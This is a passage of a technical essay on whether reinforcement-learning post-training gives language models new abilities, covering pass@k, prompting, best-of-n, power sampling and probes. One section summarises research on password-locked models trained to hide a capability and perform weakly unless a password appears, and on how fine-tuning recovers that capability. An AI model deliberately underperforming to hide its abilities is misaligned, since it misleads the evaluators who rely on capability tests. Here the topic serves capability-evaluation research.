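The first row has the same p as the hypothetical checkpoint's hardest maths problem, so even that problem could consist of steps that the model sometimes gets right.

Training directly on the twenty-step task with RLVR couldn't work when the model gets each step right 50% of the time, because only about one in 131,000 groups of eight answers would contain a success. But on four-step tasks, 40% of groups would. If training on these raised the success rate to 80% per step, 9% of groups on the twenty-step task would contain a success, and the model could then be trained on it directly.

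Results on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, fit this pattern. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a 1.5B model trained only on puzzles with three or four numbers solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, well above the rate of its starting checkpoint. On six-number puzzles, models reached about 40%.

The twenty-step model has learned a new skill if a skill means a whole task, because the starting checkpoint almost always fails at k = 1,024 and the trained model almost always succeeds. If each step counts as a skill, training only made twenty existing skills more reliable. Both descriptions fit the same data, so more sampling can't show which is right.

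Yang's evidence supports the second description for the problems studied. A language model compared correct answers from trained models with wrong ones from their checkpoints, on problems the checkpoints sometimes solved. It identified 26 decisive steps, and a second search found all of them in the checkpoints' other samples. In a separate comparison, a human reader confirmed ten steps that seemed new in the trained models' answers, and nine of these appeared in the checkpoints' samples.

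The composition studies show that a model can have every part of a task and still be unable to join them, even after more practice on the parts, so a list of steps is not enough. One could count joining as another step, which some models would then lack. But steps can also be defined so small that none is ever new. Any model can write each token in a proof, so a ceiling claim about token-sized steps is as empty as one about non-zero probability. A step-based claim is falsifiable only if whoever makes it lists the steps in advance and tests each one with the earlier steps supplied.

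The task is the more useful unit for predicting what a model will be able to do after training. A developer who samples a base model a thousand times on a twenty-step task and sees no success would be wrong to conclude that training can't make the model succeed.

### From 32 billion parameters to frontier systems

The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Yang found slightly more reach in four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters than in any smaller one, but reach was at most 1.3 points on the main physics set. A more lenient answer checker cut the 32B model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4. Yang leaves open whether reach grows with model size.

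A model of any size gets no learning signal when every answer it samples fails, so this problem should affect frontier systems too. However, a larger training run samples more answers and can find rarer successes. A developer can also combine RLVR with distillation, partial credit and carefully ordered tasks, which produced the largest expansions in small models. On the other hand, a stronger base model solves more problems within 1,024 attempts, which leaves fewer for training to add. The small-model results are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much the problem limits frontier systems.

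An AI proof of an open mathematical problem shows what the finished system can do, but it doesn't by itself show whether further training passed the base model's sampling limit. The base model might have found the same proof once in ten thousand attempts or once in 10⁴⁰. To tell these apart, someone would have to sample that system's own base model on the same problem, with the same tools and a stated sampling budget. A proof checker could grade the attempts. It would be harder to get a fair attempt from a base model that has never learned to follow instructions or use the tools.

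## What can few-shot prompts and best-of-n sampling prove?

A base model can fail a problem because the prompt doesn't make the task clear. Evaluators have two common ways to test it more fairly without changing its weights. In few-shot prompting, they put worked examples in the prompt. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers and use a selector to pick one. Success with either method shows that the model can perform the task without further training, but failure with both is much weaker evidence that it can't.

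### Lower bounds and upper bounds

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines the prompting test. A model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt makes it perform well, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. In the paper's example of translating single words from French, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

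Under this definition, every prompt an evaluator tries gives a lower bound on the model's capability. If the model answers 60% of the questions correctly with one prompt, it would answer at least 60% correctly with the best reasonable prompt. If it scores 0% with fifty prompts, it could still score 60% with another reasonable prompt, which is why Greenblatt and colleagues say it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability.

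More sampling doesn't solve this problem. After 1,024 failures with one prompt, p is below about 0.0029 at 95% confidence, but only for that prompt. This bound holds because the answers are random draws from the model. Fifty failed prompts give no similar bound on the remaining prompts, because an evaluator doesn't choose prompts at random from all reasonable ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts.

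Elicitation can show that a particular gain didn't require training. Suppose a base model scores 20%, fine-tuning raises this to 60%, and someone then finds a prompt that gets 60% from the base model. The fine-tuning only elicited performance that a prompt could also elicit. But this doesn't establish a ceiling, because it doesn't show that the base model can't score above 60%.

Anyone who claims that training never adds a skill beyond the reach of prompting can always answer a counterexample by asking for a better prompt. Pass@k has the same problem when k isn't fixed. To make the claim refutable, its defender has to fix the prompts in advance, or at least a search procedure and its budget.

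### Examples can identify a task or teach it

A few-shot prompt for judging film reviews might contain 16 reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". These examples could help by showing the model that the task is sentiment analysis, which it learned in pretraining, and that would clearly be elicitation. They could also help by teaching the model which reviews get which label, but it is less clear that this counts as elicitation.

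Min, Lyu and colleagues separated the two in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) by replacing the labels in the examples with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 percentage points, and by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In several settings, examples with only wrong labels gave more than 90% of the improvement that correctly labeled examples gave.

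Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. With the standard way of scoring answers, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. The examples had to show the kind of text and the possible labels, but they mostly didn't have to match the two correctly. For these tasks, the examples identified a skill that the models already had.

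Larger models do use the pairing of inputs and labels in the examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed every label in the examples but graded against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that had already been post-trained, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's PaLM, which had only been pretrained, fell to as low as 31%. Its instruction-tuned versions never fell below the guessing rate, so post-training had made the model less able to override its existing associations.

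Pan, Gao and colleagues named the two effects *task recognition* and *task learning* in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023). They measured recognition with random labels and learning with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, reassigned for each test question. Across 16 datasets, accuracy with arbitrary symbols improved with model size and with the number of examples, while accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the normal labels.

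More recent work supports the distinction but not the need for a very large model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two effects to different attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including models with only about 1.2 billion parameters, could learn reversed labels on text-understanding tasks.

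Even task learning is weak evidence that a prompt can teach a skill. A model that labels good reviews 1 and bad reviews 0 still has to recognise a good review, which it learned to do in pretraining. With two classes, the prompt only has to show which symbol stands for which class. The symbols also helped less on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition.

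De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that learning from a prompt meets the mathematical definition of learning but is limited on unseen tasks. In the paper's experiments, the models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to changes in the kind of data.

### A thousand examples

Longer prompts can raise the lower bound a great deal, so an evaluator who tries only a few examples may greatly underestimate what prompting can do. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi et al., 2024) tested a version of Llama-2-7B that could read 80,000 tokens. The model received up to about 2,000 labelled examples from datasets such as Banking-77, which involves sorting customers' questions into 77 categories. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets.

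The model probably gained most of this by finding similar examples in the prompt and copying their labels. Accuracy barely fell when Bertsch and colleagues let each example interact only with nearby examples, while the test question could still draw on all of them. Selecting similar examples by word overlap helped greatly when the prompt was short. On Banking-77, it beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example but by only 4.9 with 1,500.

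Such a prompt arguably does more than elicit a skill, because its examples supply the conventions that the datasets' creators chose for their categories. The same 1,000 examples could also be used for fine-tuning, and the LIMA experiment used a different fine-tuning set of the same size. If fine-tuning on 1,000 examples counts as teaching, then putting them in a prompt can't prove that the model already had the skill.

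This experiment also contradicts the claim that fine-tuning can't beat the best prompt of up to 80,000 tokens. On most of the datasets, full fine-tuning on far more examples than would fit in the prompt gave the best accuracy. This is only a minor failure of the prompting ceiling, though, because sorting banking questions a little more accurately is hardly a new skill.

### A language from a grammar book

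Kalamang is a recently documented language that is unlikely to have been in language models' pretraining data. The benchmark *Machine Translation from One Book* tests how well a model translates with a 500-page Kalamang grammar in its prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues examined which parts of the book help. They scored translations by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

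| Material in the prompt | Length in words, roughly | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only its translated sentences and words | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only its explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A few translated sentences for each word in the input | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the translated sentences. The scores closely followed the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and the grammatical explanations added no significant benefit beyond the words they contained. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found a similar result for Manchu, where grammar excerpts helped little compared with a dictionary and translated sentences.

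Gemini therefore passed this prompting test largely because the prompt supplied the Kalamang. The model contributed English and a general ability to build translations from similar sentences. The prompt isn't reasonable by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, because it contains the equivalent of the French dictionary.

Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's translated sentences. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. Anyone who counts Gemini's score as evidence of a skill it already had would have to explain why fine-tuning NLLB on sentences from the same book counts as teaching.

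The label experiments and the Kalamang experiment suggest a practical check, removing or scrambling the prompt's content and measuring how much performance drops. Performance on sentiment analysis barely drops with random labels, so the skill came from the model. Removing the translated sentences from the Kalamang book lowered Gemini's score by nearly 12 points. The check shows how much of the success depends on what the evaluator put in the prompt, but it doesn't cleanly separate the model's skill from the prompt's contribution, because most useful prompts supply some information.

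### A long enough prompt is a program

Most language models are built on a type of network called a transformer. Qiu, Xu and colleagues prove in *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) that there is a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt for each function has a fixed length and works for every input.

In their proof, Qiu and colleagues treat the prompt as a program for a simple imaginary machine. The machine has two tapes of zeros and ones and seven instructions: move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the current cell is 0, jump if it is 1, and halt. They choose the transformer's weights so that it carries out these instructions and records each step as it goes, which lets it reconstruct the state of the tapes. A task that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer,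 needs at most on the order of t log t steps on this machine.

If a prompt of any length can be used to show a skill, this transformer has every computable skill. Yet it has never been trained, and all its information about a task comes from the prompt. A ceiling claim based on unlimited prompting would be trivially true of such a model, because it already has every skill that training could add.

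The theorem doesn't show that real language models are universal in this way. It assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention and weights built for the purpose. The theorem also requires long answers, since transformers that must answer immediately can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Pretrained models also make mistakes. If a model carries out each instruction correctly 99.9% of the time and any mistake makes the program fail, it completes a 10,000-step program about once in 22,000 attempts.

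The prompting test can become trivial even if a real model isn't universal. The 30 answers to a year's AIME problems take up only 90 digits, so an evaluator could paste them into the prompt, and any model that can look up and copy an answer would get full marks. To prevent this, the evaluator should choose the prompt before seeing the test problems and limit its length, measured in bits, for instance.

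### Choosing among n answers

Best-of-n can only return an answer that the model has already written. If all n answers are wrong, even a perfect selector fails, so the best-of-n score can't exceed pass@n. The relationship is

best-of-n score = pass@n × s

where s is the chance that the selector picks a correct answer when there is at least one. If pass@100 is 80% and best-of-100 scores 52%, then s is 65%. The missing 28 points come from the selector, and a better selector could recover them without any change to the model. With the true reward as the selector, as Chen and colleagues note, best-of-n is exactly pass@n.

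The size of the shortfall depends on how rare the correct answers are. In the AIME 2024 data from Wen and colleagues, the base model Qwen2.5-32B gave at least one correct answer on 26 of the 30 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem, but it was correct in at least 20% of attempts on only five. A perfect selector would score 26. On the 21 problems where correct answers were rarer, choosing the most common answer would work only if the wrong answers were varied enough that no single one was more common than the correct one.

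Choosing the most common answer uses no outside information, so any success is due to the model. But using an answer key to pick one of 1,000 answers can add up to log₂ 1,000 bits of information, or about 10. An AIME answer, an integer from 0 to 999, also contains about 10 bits. If a program simply listed all 1,000 integers, the answer key would supply all the information about which one was correct.

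With a formal proof, the selector contributes much less. Specifying a 500-token proof from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes up to about 7,500 bits, and choosing among 1,000 attempts supplies at most about 10 of them. A proof checker also works when nobody knows the answer in advance. Best-of-n with a checker is therefore a fair measure of what the model and checker can do together, although it doesn't show that the model could recognise a correct proof by itself.

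### How far selection moves the model

Best-of-n produces a new distribution over answers, and its KL divergence from the base model's distribution has a simple upper bound:

log n − (n − 1)/n

To see where this comes from, suppose the selector ranks all possible answers with no ties. Let u be the share of the model's answers that rank below a given answer. For a single random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is

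∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits). A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers used it as if it were exact. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the selector prefers 1. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is tiny for long texts.

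That result assumes that no two answers get the same reward, but a verifier gives the same reward to all correct answers. With random choices between equally good answers, the divergence depends on p. For the hypothetical checkpoint's four maths problems and n = 1,000, the results are:

| p | Score with a random selector | Score with a verifier | Divergence with a verifier, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
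| 0.3 | 30% | Almost exactly 100% | 1.2 |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 86% | 5.0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | One in a billion | About one in a million | 0.000006 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | One in 10⁴⁰ | About one in 10³⁷ | Almost exactly 0 |

The table also shows that best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely, whichever selector is used, because the chosen answer has to appear among the n draws. This limit doesn't apply to training. In the earlier example, the ideal reinforcement learning update raised a solution's probability from one in a million to 99.8%.

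A small divergence can still be useful evidence of elicitation. Suppose a trained model solves a problem 90% of the time and its divergence from the base model on that prompt is 5.9 nats. Grouping the answers into right and wrong can't increase the divergence, so

0.9 log(0.9/p) + 0.1 log(0.1/(1 − p)) ≤ 5.9

where p is the base model's success probability. Solving this gives p of at least about 0.001, so the base model could solve the problem within a few thousand attempts. As with the probability ratio, a large value is less informative, because it may only reflect different wording.

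Selection can also make a model look better without making it more correct. Beirami and colleagues show that the selector can rank the best-of-n answer above a single ordinary answer up to n/(n + 1) of the time. At n = 1,000 this is 99.9%, which is possible even on a problem where every answer is wrong. Selection also reduces variety. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n on the KL divergence from the base model to best-of-n. At n = 1,000 the bound is about 992 nats, because best-of-1,000 almost never returns the answers that the selector ranks low.

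### Models with deliberately hidden skills

Researchers rarely know a model's full capability, so they can't tell how far an elicitation result falls short of it. To create cases where they did know, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password measured the hidden capability, and the researchers then tested how much of it other methods could recover without the password.

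The locked models were trained to perform badly on ordinary prompts. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the locked model learned to answer badly even when the prompt included a correctly answered example. An evaluator who relied on such prompts would have concluded that the model lacked knowledge it had. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to block clever prompts, so they caution that these models are a poor test of prompting in general.

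Fine-tuning recovered much more. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and competition maths, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. A single solution can't teach a model to solve thousands of other problems, so this is strong evidence that fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one area of maths also restored performance in the others.

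The quality of the demonstrations mattered. Solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level, but no number of these solutions brought them up to their true ability. On a task that involved explaining errors in code, the models remained far below their true ability even when fine-tuned on the reference answers. An evaluator using fine-tuning would have underestimated the models in both cases.

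The results of reinforcement learning depended on how the locked model behaved at the start. In one method, the researchers sampled 640 answers, fine-tuned the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining errors if the locked model imitated a good enough weak model. It did worse on maths when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at maths, because the locked model rarely wrote a correct solution. When the locked model produced random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

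In that last result, the weights contained the skill, and the password would have revealed it, but reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce. This matters for the RLVR dispute because a base model may have a skill even if RLVR fails to improve its performance on the task.

Naturally hidden skills could be harder to recover than password-locked ones. The researchers had trained the models specifically to perform well with the password, which probably made the skill easier to recover. In a toy experiment, they compared small models that learned to hide a skill during their initial training with models that learned to hide it afterwards. The first group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the skill to the same extent.

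## Can sampling alone recover the gains of reinforcement learning?

Pass@k needs an answer key to identify the correct answer, and a prompt can add information. Under a stricter test that allows neither, a gain from training counts as "already in the model" only if a training-free procedure reproduces it in the single answer it returns, using only the base model's probabilities.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* compares such procedures by their *recovery rate*:

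R = (pass@1 of the procedure − pass@1 of the base model) / (pass@1 of the trained model − pass@1 of the base model)

If the base model scores 40%, the trained model 60% and the procedure 55%, the recovery rate is 75%. The rate compares averages, so a procedure can recover the whole gain while solving different problems from the trained model. It also becomes meaningless when training barely helped, because the gain it divides by is then close to zero.

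### Sharpening whole answers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed the best-known procedure. If RLVR only concentrates probability on answers that the base model already favours, they reasoned, then concentrating it directly should work about as well. Their target is the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α above 1 and rescales:

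P_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over every possible answer y′. At α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Sampling at temperature 1/α raises each token's probability to the power α and rescales after every token. This ignores how likely the rest of the answer will be, so it isn't equivalent to sampling whole answers with their probabilities raised to the power α. The table adapts an example from Karan and Du in which an answer has two tokens, each either a or b, and α is 2.

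| Answer | Base model | Temperature 1/2 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 38% | 55% |
| ba | 28% | 31% | 22% |
| bb | 28% | 31% | 22% |

The base model starts with b 56% of the time, because b has two possible continuations. A low temperature strengthens that preference, so the most likely answer, ab, appears less often than before. The power distribution favours ab from the first token. In a maths problem, b could be a natural-looking first step that leads to many solutions, each with a low probability, and a could be one that leads to a single solution with a high probability.

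Power sampling can fail on a problem that the base model usually solves, because the formula doesn't take correctness into account. Suppose a model gives three correct solutions a probability of 0.2 each and one wrong solution 0.4. The model is right 60% of the time, but the power distribution at α = 4 is right only 16% of the time. The ideal RLVR update would raise the probability of all three correct solutions, because the verifier identifies them.

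In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) took a majority vote over eight answers and found that switching from ordinary samples to power samples lowered the score in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. Sharpening can make correct answers more common on average and still lower the majority-vote score if it strengthens the leading wrong answer even more.

### How the sampler works

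Nobody can compute the sum over all answers, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose total is unknown. It repeatedly proposes a change and accepts or rejects it:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, keep everything before it and regenerate the rest.
3. Keep the new version with probability min(1, p(new)^α · q(old) / (p(old)^α · q(new))), where q is the chance that regeneration would produce that version from the other one. Otherwise restore the old version.
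4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block. Stop when the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The unknown sum cancels in step 3 because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the regenerated text came from the base model at temperature 1, a new version half as likely as the old one would replace it an eighth of the time at α = 4. With enough repetitions, the output would follow the power distribution. At ten repetitions per block, the procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

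Karan and Du compared the sampling method with models trained on maths problems using GRPO. The recovery rates below are calculated from their scores, and all figures are percentages.

| Base model and benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | After GRPO | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 92 |
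| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 | 117 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 | 126 |

These results are good evidence that the base models already had the capability behind most of this particular MATH500 gain. Lowering the temperature alone, without a special sampler, recovered 67% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. Power sampling beat GRPO on code, but the GRPO models had been trained only on maths.

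A weak training run can exaggerate sampling's advantage over reinforcement learning. In a third comparison, Karan and Du tested Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, an already post-trained model, and GRPO lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling beat the GRPO-trained model by almost 60 points, but that gap is weak evidence of what successful reinforcement learning adds.

### Harder problems

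*What RL Brings to Reasoning* repeated the test in October 2026 on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. GRPO had raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling, with the same limit of 8,192 tokens, scored about 10.9%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, scored 11.7% (14 problems) with a fraction of the compute. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling did worse than both greedy decoding and ordinary sampling on the 2024 and 2025 problems.

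In the later study, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 across three base models. Karan and Du reported 86% and 87%, partly because they used a different baseline. They measured from temperature 1, while the later study measured from temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, which already removes many bad tokens. Karan and Du's recovery rates fall to 61% and 70% when measured from temperature 0.25.

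The training runs also differed in how much they lengthened answers. On MATH500, answers from Karan and Du's GRPO model averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 for its base model. In the later study, training roughly doubled the average length on AIME, from about 3,200 to 6,500 tokens. A run that teaches or elicits long reasoning may be harder to imitate by sharpening than one that mostly makes short answers more reliable.

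The sampler may also have failed. The later study divided its longer token limit into 16 blocks, again with ten repetitions each, so each block covered 512 tokens instead of 192. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repeated text roughly doubled.

### Does the sampler reach its target?

A second paper from October 2026, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss), found that the existing samplers do not come close to the power distribution at realistic budgets. As α grows, Karan and Du's sampler accepts almost any change that raises the text's probability and rejects almost all others, so it reaches a likely answer and stays there.

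Talwar and colleagues found a similar failure in a faster method, *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026). It grows many candidates in parallel, drops those that fit the target badly and copies the rest. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 71.5% on MATH500 and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, while Karan and Du's sampler scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long. But when they ran Power-SMC with 64 candidates, Talwar and colleagues found that the final candidates came from only six distinct beginnings.

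Talwar and colleagues then tested a version of best-of-n that was not designed to match the power distribution. It generated 16 answers at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, replaced the rest with copies of the four most likely. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH500 with this method and 70.6% with Power-SMC in the same tests. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding likely answers, whether or not they follow the power distribution.

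They trained models towards the true target to see what it would do. In the formula for the ideal reinforcement learning update, a reward of β(α − 1) log p₀ leads to this target because it multiplies p₀ by p₀^(α − 1), which gives p₀^α. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) derives the same result. The power distribution is therefore what reinforcement learning would ideally produce if the only reward were the model's own confidence. This training breaks the training-free rule, but it uses no answer key.

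The results varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, up from 75.4% and 35.1% with low-temperature sampling. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored lower on MATH500 than it did with Power-SMC. Qwen2.5-7B, the only base model of the three, collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and raising that probability to the power α magnifies the gap between short and long answers. If each token has probability 0.9, a given 10-token answer is about 13,000 times as likely as a given 100-token one, and at α = 4 it is 3 × 10¹⁶ times as likely. The approximate samplers avoid this collapse because their samples do not follow the target distribution.

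One sampler's failure is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks a skill. The sampler may not have reached its target, or the target may have been a poor way to find correct answers. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved results by changing only where the text is cut. In a 3,000-token solution, a random cut falls within the first 30 tokens only 1% of the time, so the sampler seldom changes the solution's method. They cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. On AIME 2026, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 13.1% with these cuts, 9.5% with random cuts and 6.4% with low-temperature sampling.

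That sampler also beat best-of-n in 11 of 12 comparisons with matched token budgets, so selection among finished answers doesn't explain all of its gains. Even the random-cut version beat low temperature on AIME 2026 with Qwen3-8B-Base, scoring 9.5% against 6.4%, although power sampling had hurt the same model on earlier AIME problems in the other study. Other refinements have reduced the computation that power sampling needs. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 12.6 times from skipping blocks where the model was confident.

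Samplers keep improving, so a claim that sampling can recover a gain from reinforcement learning is testable only if whoever makes it fixes the sampler, settings and token budget in advance, as with prompting. The claim failed on AIME with Karan and Du's sampler at 8,192 tokens.

### One opening word

Fixing the first two tokens of every response is much simpler than power sampling and can recover more of the gains. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, letting the base model write the rest of each response. To choose the tokens, they listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to use, sampled answers to 30 training problems after each one, and picked the opening whose answers agreed with each other most. The search used no answer key and no other trained model.

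For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the search selected a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay". This opening raised MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, above the 75% of the version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of the trained version. Choosing one of 20 openings for a whole benchmark supplies at most about 4.3 bits, far too little to contain the solutions, so this is the clearest case of a gain that came from ability the base model already had.

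Whether this skill counts toward a pretraining ceiling depends on when the model was trained on the relevant data. Olmo's developers ended its pretraining with a phase called mid-training, on selected data that included synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues reran part of this phase after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout. Opening the response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, up from 2.4% without the edit. The opening word elicits reasoning because the model has seen it at the start of worked reasoning. If the developers had used the same traces in a later fine-tuning run, the skill would have counted as a product of post-training.

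The effect was smaller on the harder AIME problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* forced Qwen3-4B-Base to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, which raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2% and recovered 35% of the gain. This estimate is rough, because forcing "Alright, I" recovered only 17% and the base model's own score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. The researchers took the word from the trained model, but Wang and colleagues found it by search in a larger Qwen3 model without taking it from a trained one. This part of the gain therefore also looks like elicitation.

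### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

The highest recovery rate on AIME came from a procedure that uses both models. At each step, the researchers compared the base model's most likely next token with the trained model's. If the two differed, they used the trained model's choice; otherwise, they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the score rose to 18.4%, a recovery rate of 90.5% (95% interval, 77% to 109%).

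Other studies found the same pattern. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), fewer than 40 effective substitutions per response raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from about 8% to 25%, matching its trained version. Putting a few of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers undid the gain. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) matched a trained model by replacing 1–4% of tokens, and its subtitle describes this as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning".

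The substitutions don't show that the base model already had the trained model's skill, just as a novice who wins at chess with a grandmaster choosing one move in every 25 hasn't shown a grandmaster's skill. The trained model's help was also not negligible. It supplied roughly 250 of the 6,200 or so tokens in an average mixed AIME response. Even if each of those tokens only settled a choice between two options, together they could carry up to 250 bits, while an AIME answer contains about 10. The procedure also can't predict what training will achieve, because it requires a model that has already been trained.

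Borrowing can help locate the change that training made. The base model's uncertainty largely predicts where the two models will diverge, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* got about the same accuracy when it used only that uncertainty to decide where to intervene. Choosing the right token is harder. After the opening "Alright", inserting the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.7%, while inserting the trained model's gave 18.4%. Fixed rules did worse than no intervention. The base model's score fell to 4.5% when it was forced to write "Wait" at set points in the solution, a word the trained model often uses before checking its work.

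## Does a skill count if it can be read from the model's activations?

Pass@k, prompting and power sampling all evaluate a model by the text it writes. Researchers can also examine its *activations*, the numbers each layer computes for each token before the model outputs next-token probabilities. If a simple classifier, called a *probe*, can read the right answer from a base model's activations, the model arguably already had the skill, even if it never writes that answer.

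### How a probe works

A model with 8 billion parameters typically represents each token at each layer as a list h of about 4,000 numbers. To find out whether these numbers distinguish correct from incorrect answers, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect questions with answers labelled correct or incorrect.
2. Run the model on each question and answer without changing its weights, and record h at one layer, often for the last token.
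3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for incorrect ones.
4. Choose the best layer on a separate set of questions, then test the probe on questions it has never seen.

A linear probe scores an answer by taking a weighted sum of the model's activations. Researchers often report the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

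### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test whether models contain facts that they don't express. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and define knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

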